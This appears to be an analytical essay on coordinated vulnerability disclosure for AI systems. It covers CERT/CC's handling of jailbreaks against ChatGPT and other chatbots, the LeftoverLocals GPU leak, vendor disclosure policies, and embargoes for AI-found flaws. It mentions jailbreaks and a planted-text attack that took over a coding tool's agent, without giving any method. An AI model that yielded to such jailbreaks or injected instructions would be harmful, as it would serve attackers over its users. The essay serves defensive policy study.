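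The most basic problem is that in AI it isn't always clear "what 'fixing' a vulnerability might mean", as CERT/CC writes. A developer can retain the model but filter its inputs, retrain it, use another program to check its answers, or tell people not to use it for certain jobs. This matters for timing, as VU#425163 shows, because the parties to an embargo need to know what they are waiting for. CERT/CC offers little guidance on this beyond advice to keep talking and adapt to each community's needs.

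In November 2023, Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* announced a team for such cases, AISIRT. The team analyses, responds to and researches both attacks on AI systems and vulnerabilities in them. It covers all kinds of AI, with most emphasis on critical infrastructure, defence and national security. People report AI vulnerabilities to it through CERT/CC's existing web form, so they don't have to decide first whether they have found an AI flaw or an ordinary one.

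Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill described the team's early experience at the RSA security conference in 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, their first lesson was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities". They had found problems throughout AI systems, not just in the models, and thought that established security processes were mature enough to build on. But the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder, and the tools for finding flaws were not good enough. McIlvenny estimated that at least 20% of the team's structure would have to change.

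These lessons support CERT/CC's position, but less strongly than they seem to. McIlvenny defined AI vulnerabilities as ordinary software flaws, susceptibility to adversarial attacks, and flaws that allow combined cyber and AI attacks. That definition made the team likely to find security problems. A team that serves defence and national security organisations is also unlikely to receive many complaints about unfair hiring software.

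In August 2024 Householder and eight colleagues, including McIlvenny and VanHoudnos, published a white paper on CERT/CC's AI casework, *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a tool for reporting AI flaws, cites the white paper to support its statement that coordinators such as CERT/CC have begun to include AI vulnerabilities in their existing procedures.

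### A separate process for AI flaws

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that those procedures are not enough. Many of the most serious complaints about AI concern bias and other social harms, which security teams don't usually count as vulnerabilities. Machine learning systems also make mistakes routinely, so a report that a spam filter missed one email is nearly useless. It matters a great deal, though, if someone reports an easy way to get any email past the filter.

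Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a process for reporting "flaws", which they define as any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. The vendor first publishes a model card, which states the system's purpose, expected performance and known problems. A user who sees the system contradict the card submits the inputs and the resulting outputs. The vendor accepts or rejects the report, and the user can appeal a rejection to a panel of independent experts. If the vendor accepts a flaw, automatic tests check later versions of the model for its return. The researchers arranged a trial of the process for DEF CON, a hacking conference, in 2024.

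Part of Cattell and colleagues' argument depends on their definition of vulnerability. They use the CVE programme's, which requires a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. CERT/CC's wider definition covers any way to break a security policy, even an unstated one, and some of Cattell and colleagues' flaws fit it. For example, one of their sample model cards describes a malware detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless programs and misses 10% of malicious ones. Someone who finds a reliable way to get malware past the detector can make it exceed the stated miss rate, and Spring and colleagues had already suggested treating acceptable error rates as a security policy.

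CERT/CC also treated a machine learning flaw as a vulnerability in 2019, when it published a vulnerability note about a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector. Cattell and colleagues report, however, that the flaw received no CVE ID. The CVE programme was also looser than the definition suggests. Its 2020 rules, which Spring and colleagues quote, disclaimed any strict definition and required an issue to be counted as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one.

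The objection still holds for bias, which the wider definition doesn't cover. A hiring model might rank women below equally qualified men without anyone having attacked it or gained access to anything they shouldn't have. It would be a stretch to call fairness a *security* policy, even if one might call it an unstated policy. Spring and colleagues left fairness and equity out of their paper because people don't usually consider them security questions.

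A new definition would also leave the problem of proof unsolved. In the clinic example, the developer repeated the steps once and knew the flaw was real. One unfair ranking proves much less, because any model makes some mistakes. The person reporting it needs a sample of rankings, and that sample may be skewed. The vendor can reject a sound report by citing data that only it can see. A coordinator can only help the two sides agree, but the proposed panel could examine the vendor's confidential data and decide.

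The proposal's weak point is that the vendor writes the card. The vendor may exclude known problems that it does not intend to solve, or cannot solve, within a year, and users can report few problems if the vendor promises little. Cattell and colleagues would add new uses to the card once those uses become common, but do not specify how common a use must be.

One of their sample exclusions describes almost the same vulnerability as VU#425163. In it, they warn users that an image model is vulnerable to slightly altered inputs and should not be used for sensitive applications. They take such attacks less seriously than CERT/CC does, and cite research in which simply compressing the image defeated them. CERT/CC had warned in 2020 that preprocessing the input doesn't work against an attacker who expects it. Still, a warning on the card would reach deployers before they installed the model. CERT/CC's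 note named no products, so deployers could tell whether it applied only if they knew how the vendor had trained the model.

Much of the proposed process is ordinary coordinated disclosure, with a private report, a chance for the vendor to respond and a public record at the end. A coordinator could take both kinds of report through the same channel but apply a different standard of evidence to each. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) presents a paper by 34 researchers in machine learning, law, security and other fields who want to build on security practice in this way. They designed bounties for flaws and drafted a standard flaw report and legal language to protect people who investigate AI systems in good faith.

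## AI cases and AI bug finders, 2024 to 2026

### A leak in graphics chips

In September 2023 Tyler Sorensen of the security firm Trail of Bits reported a flaw in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. Some GPUs did not clear their local memory, a small, fast working area, when one program finished, so another program could read the data left there. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen's team used the flaw to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user of the same machine.

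Trail of Bits sent its report to CERT/CC on 8 September, and CERT/CC began contacting vendors three days later. The finders tested 11 devices from seven vendors and saw the leak on chips from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. CERT/CC first planned to publish on 11 December. Some vendors asked for more time, so Trail of Bits moved the date to 16 January 2024. By its count, vendors had 125 days, nearly three times CERT/CC's default.

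The embargo lasted until that date, even though the group had grown to include Google, Microsoft and the Khronos Group, which publishes standards for programming GPUs. The larger group was useful because Google reported, two days before publication, that some chips from a seventh vendor, Imagination, leaked. Trail of Bits had tested only one Imagination chip and found no leak. Apple didn't answer until 13 January, after CERT/CC had tried several times to reach it. Apple said its newest processors contained fixes, but Trail of Bits had just found the leak on a recent MacBook Air. Qualcomm had patched some devices, and AMD was still working out what to do.

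CERT/CC published its own note on the agreed day, with a single CVE ID for all the affected chips. CERT/CC expected that a full fix would require work from chip makers, library developers, programmers and standards bodies.

The case was untidy, but the parties knew what the fix had to do. A GPU should clear its local memory between programs, and AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode meant to separate programs and clear data between them. Anyone can check a fix by having one program write a known number and a second program look for it. The flaw broke a rule much older than chatbots, that one user's program may not read another's memory. AI made the leaked data more sensitive, but the flaw had nothing to do with what a model had learned. LeftoverLocals therefore supports CERT/CC's view that existing practice works for the equipment AI runs on, but it provides little evidence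 about the models.

### Two chatbot cases

CERT/CC has also handled jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. David Kuszmar found one in ChatGPT in November 2024. According to the trade publication SC Media, he reported it through VINCE after failing to reach OpenAI directly. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published vulnerability note VU#733789 45 days later, on 30 January 2025.

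CERT/CC's note *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability* (2025) leaves it unclear whether OpenAI fixed anything. CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the problem, but the spokesperson it quoted only thanked the finder and described the company's general efforts, without mentioning a specific change. Further down, the note lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and includes no statement from the company. SC Media reported that the news site BleepingComputer found the jailbreak still working on the morning of publication. OpenAI may have made the jailbreak less reliable without stopping it.

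Three months later CERT/CC published VU#667211, on two jailbreaks that worked on many companies' chatbots. Kuszmar had reported one and Jacob Liddle the other. In CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the vendors' notice periods vary a lot:

| Vendor | Notified | Days before publication on 25 April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 |
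| Meta | 18 March | 38 |
| X | 8 April | 17 |
| Microsoft | no date recorded | unknown |

CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but the note contains a statement only from DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its model's protections. The note lists DeepSeek as an affected vendor but gives its status for the first jailbreak as "Not Affected". Perhaps DeepSeek accepted that the jailbreak worked but didn't consider it a vulnerability, and the form had no option for that position.

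These cases should have been easier than LeftoverLocals in one way. A company that runs its own chatbot is both vendor and deployer, so it can fix a flaw for every user at once. Companies that build products on someone else's model still need a warning, but they don't have thousands of machines to patch.

It is hard to decide what counts as a fix for a jailbreak. In the clinic example, the administrator's trick failed every time after the developers added a missing check. But a chatbot may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth, or refuse one wording and accept another. To say that a jailbreak is fixed, the parties need to agree on a set of test prompts and an acceptable success rate. Neither note gives such a measure. Without one, CERT/CC can still publish when the embargo ends, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the company used the time well.

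### What AI vendors agree to hear about

DeepSeek's answer is close to the industry's usual position. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors found in the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. The study was earlier titled *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. They classed 115 vendors (44%) as silent about AI, 103 (39%) as restrictive, and 46 (17%) as proactive, meaning that they addressed AI vulnerabilities and gave people some way to report them.

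Of the 103 vendors labeled restrictive, 96 had no disclosure channel of any kind, and only seven refused AI reports. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. The policy for the coding tool Cursor had no AI provisions, but the company had patched a flaw that let planted text take control of the tool's AI agent. OpenAI is labeled proactive, although it sends AI issues to a separate channel that offers no reward.

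Piao and colleagues report that jailbreaks are in scope 27% of the time, but this figure covers only the 11 policies that mention jailbreaks. Three of those policies accept them, which is about 1% of all the vendors studied. All nine policies that mention unauthorised access to data accept it, as do nine of the ten that mention model extraction (copying a model by querying it). Vendors readily accept an AI flaw when it resembles a traditional security breach or threatens their own property.

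Google excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and that fully preventing them may be infeasible. The first reason is partly sound. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot usually does nothing to its other users, unlike a stranger who reads a clinic's bookings and violates its patients' privacy. Anyone harmed is likely to be outside the system, such as the recipient of a phishing email. The second reason is weaker, because CERT/CC's guide has always allowed for flaws that a vendor can only reduce. Anthropic, by contrast, has paid people to find jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request.

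OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* also excludes jailbreaks and directs people to report safety problems through separate channels. That may be sensible, provided someone reads and answers those reports. Kuszmar's trouble reaching OpenAI suggests that this may not always happen.

### One report for many vendors

Someone who finds a flaw in one chatbot may suspect that it affects five others. Each company has its own form, terms and criteria for what it will accept, so the finder may report the flaw to only one. A 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, presented by Stanford CRFM, proposes a standard flaw report, protection for researchers, disclosure programmes at AI companies that cover a wide range of flaws, and a shared system that sends each report to every developer who may need it.

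FLARE-AI, an open-source website released in 2026, puts much of this into practice. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a person fills in one form, and the site turns it into a standard, machine-readable report. The person then chooses recipients, such as developers, government agencies, incident databases or the Software Engineering Institute. Reports for the Institute go into VINCE, where staff of CERT/CC and its AI response team, AISIRT, review them. If a report warrants it, the staff contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models, and can assign a CVE ID or publish a vulnerability note.

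Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project and co-wrote the Longpre paper, argues that this review across vendors is a coordinator's main contribution. Someone who finds a problem in one system usually isn't "looking across all the vendors and third-party integrators" for the same weakness. LeftoverLocals supports her argument, since Google, rather than the finder, noticed the problem in the Imagination chips. The outcome was less encouraging in VU#667211, where CERT/CC contacted seven companies about a shared weakness, but the public record contains one reply and no tested fix. A better reporting form helps with contacting companies, which was already easier than getting replies and fixes from them.

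Using FLARE-AI's link to VINCE also no longer counts as reporting to the US government. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, reports made through the older VINCE still go to CERT/CC, but since 17 November 2026 anyone who wants CISA to act has had to use the agency's own VINCE-NT.

### Why AI finders shorten embargoes

AI has become very good at finding ordinary software flaws. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, now expects about 66,000 new CVE entries in 2026, more than 46% above its original forecast, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The causes include AI-assisted discovery and changes in how organisations report flaws.

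The bigger change for embargoes may be how often two people find the same flaw. In November 2026 Anthropic gave this as a reason for cutting its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest. The old policy assumed that rediscovery was unlikely and that fixes moved at human speed. Anthropic now sees more rediscovery, because if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It also thinks models can help write the fixes.

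A rough calculation shows how much the rediscovery rate matters. The highest annual estimate that Householder and colleagues cited in 2017 was 22%. At that rate, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery from about 6% to 2%, which hardly seems to justify rushing a patch. If others rediscovered 20% of flaws every month, the same cut would lower the chance from about 49% to 20%. Anthropic published no rate, so its argument supports a shorter window but doesn't show that 30 days is the right one.

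Open-source maintainers had been arguing since the spring about whether to embargo flaws found with language models. On a security mailing list in April, Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to stop doing so. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, and thought such flaws should already count as public. Lang (2026), writing from Red Hat in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, supported him and said the company was seeing duplicate reports. A later contributor to the thread had seen little evidence of duplicates, having sent about a dozen reports to one large project without hearing of any. A dozen reports are too few to settle much, because even if one report in ten were a duplicate, a set of twelve would contain none 28% of the time.

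Rediscovery by honest researchers is also only a proxy for whether attackers have the flaw. The security firm VulnCheck found that in the first half of 2026 attackers were no more likely to exploit AI-found flaws than others, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. But Cybersecurity Dive cites a March finding by the security firm Mandiant that exploits arrived an average of seven days before patches, an average that covers only flaws attackers did exploit. Together the figures suggest that most AI-found flaws are not emergencies, but that there is very little time to fix the dangerous ones. Anthropic's two-speed policy, which keeps a seven-day limit for flaws already under attack, fits these findings reasonably well.

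### The PHP leak

The largest test of an embargo on AI-found flaws came in October 2026, with two critical flaws in PHP, the open-source language behind much of the web. One let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the security firm Calif found one of the two using an OpenAI model, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found both. This is the kind of overlap Anthropic describes.

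The parties planned to publish on Thursday 22 October. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, recounts how news of the flaws got out two days earlier. Someone posted about them anonymously on the forum Hacker News and took the post down, but screenshots had already spread. A picture of an attack tool also leaked. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed the flaws and gave their CVE IDs. PHP's developers released the patches on Wednesday, a day early.

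Daubois writes that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details people needed to protect themselves. People spreading the rumours recommended a settings change as the remedy and missed the stopgap that worked. Householder and colleagues advise against teasing because attackers can learn from a hint, but in this case the hints also misled defenders.

*PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports the accusation against Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of an exploit justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, thinks those reports are unconvincing. Under Householder's Vultron rules, good evidence of a working exploit is a reason to end an embargo for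 everyone. When one company ships fixes before the rest, it puts the other companies' customers at risk.

This embargo failed because people who already knew the secret, or had heard it from someone who did, revealed it, not because someone rediscovered the vulnerability. A shorter embargo gives people less time to leak the secret, but the risk also depends on how many people know it.

OpenAI's plan for future cases, which it drew from the PHP response, tries to control that number by telling people in stages:

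1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, write a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Selected organisations get a head start, for instance to adapt the patch to older versions or write filters that block attacks.
3. The group informs governments.
4. Once the fix and the date are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After release, everyone publishes guidance and helps people install the patch.

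Maintainers decide who hears early, based on whom an organisation protects, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. This answers the fairness question that Householder and colleagues raised in 2017 better than Intel did with Meltdown. The trade-off between early notice and leaks remains, because the fourth stage widens the group when the details are most useful to an attacker. OpenAI is still asking how to weigh the two and how long windows should run. Still, the PHP group kept its secret for about two months and lost only a day of its planned schedule, a fairly good result for a flaw this serious.

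### The maintainers' side

PHP's developers needed those two months. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that an outside audit found one of the flaws in 2024, when nobody knew how to use it to take over a server. Each possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. The few people who understood that part of the code had other duties, and the team worked by consensus, so the fix stalled for months at a time.

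Anthropic plans to make its shorter deadlines easier to meet by attaching a patch where it can and by agreeing on a pace before it sends one project many reports. These measures help when the work is writing code, but PHP's team was stuck on which fix to choose, and another patch would have added one more option to debate. Yet the team also left the flaw unfixed for two years when no one was pressing it, and finished within about two months once outsiders showed how serious it was. That history supports setting a deadline, though not one as short as 30 days. Anthropic allows more time for flaws that are hard to fix, and its backlog suggests it will often need to. In November, it still had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier.

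Maintainers also complain about money. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation called the delay a structural failure and asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security. OpenAI described a similar problem in June, when it launched the programme under which Calif found its flaw. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that maintainers face more reports with the same limited time, and offered engineers to review findings first.

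### Gold Eagle

The US government is responding to the large number of reports with a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced it in July under an executive order of 2 June, with the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War taking part. In August CISA described its job as checking AI-generated reports and removing duplicates, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). Reports that qualify then become cases in VINCE.

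This gave CERT/CC a large role in the plan. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would "ingest AI-scale vulnerability reporting" and use automation and AI to rank the reports before passing them to CERT/CC for possible coordination. So CERT/CC still plans to have its staff negotiate with vendors.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for one. Such delays would also undermine the shorter disclosure windows. From January 2027, Anthropic aims to call in an outside coordinator if a maintainer has not answered within 15 days. For a serious flaw, the coordinator would then have 15 days left, which would run out during a three-week queue. CISA's move to VINCE-NT may reduce CERT/CC's caseload, but CISA will then need analysts to handle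 those cases.

Moussouris also worries that a central store of unpatched flaws would be an obvious target for spies and criminals, and that the Treasury lacks the trust that CERT/CC has built with researchers over decades. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor sees no need for the clearinghouse and would rather rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships. Lorenc expects most people to keep reporting to maintainers first, which is consistent with how the PHP case began. He and Stamos both work for security companies, and Chainguard runs its own coordination project.

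Companies may also hesitate to tell the government about flaws they have not yet fixed. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, says it is unclear what legal protection they would get and wants the rules amended to provide some. Critics still see a use for the clearinghouse. Moussouris thinks it could do real good by checking reports before they reach maintainers and sending fixes to everyone affected. She wants the government to record a baseline now, because otherwise nobody will be able to tell whether the clearinghouse helped.
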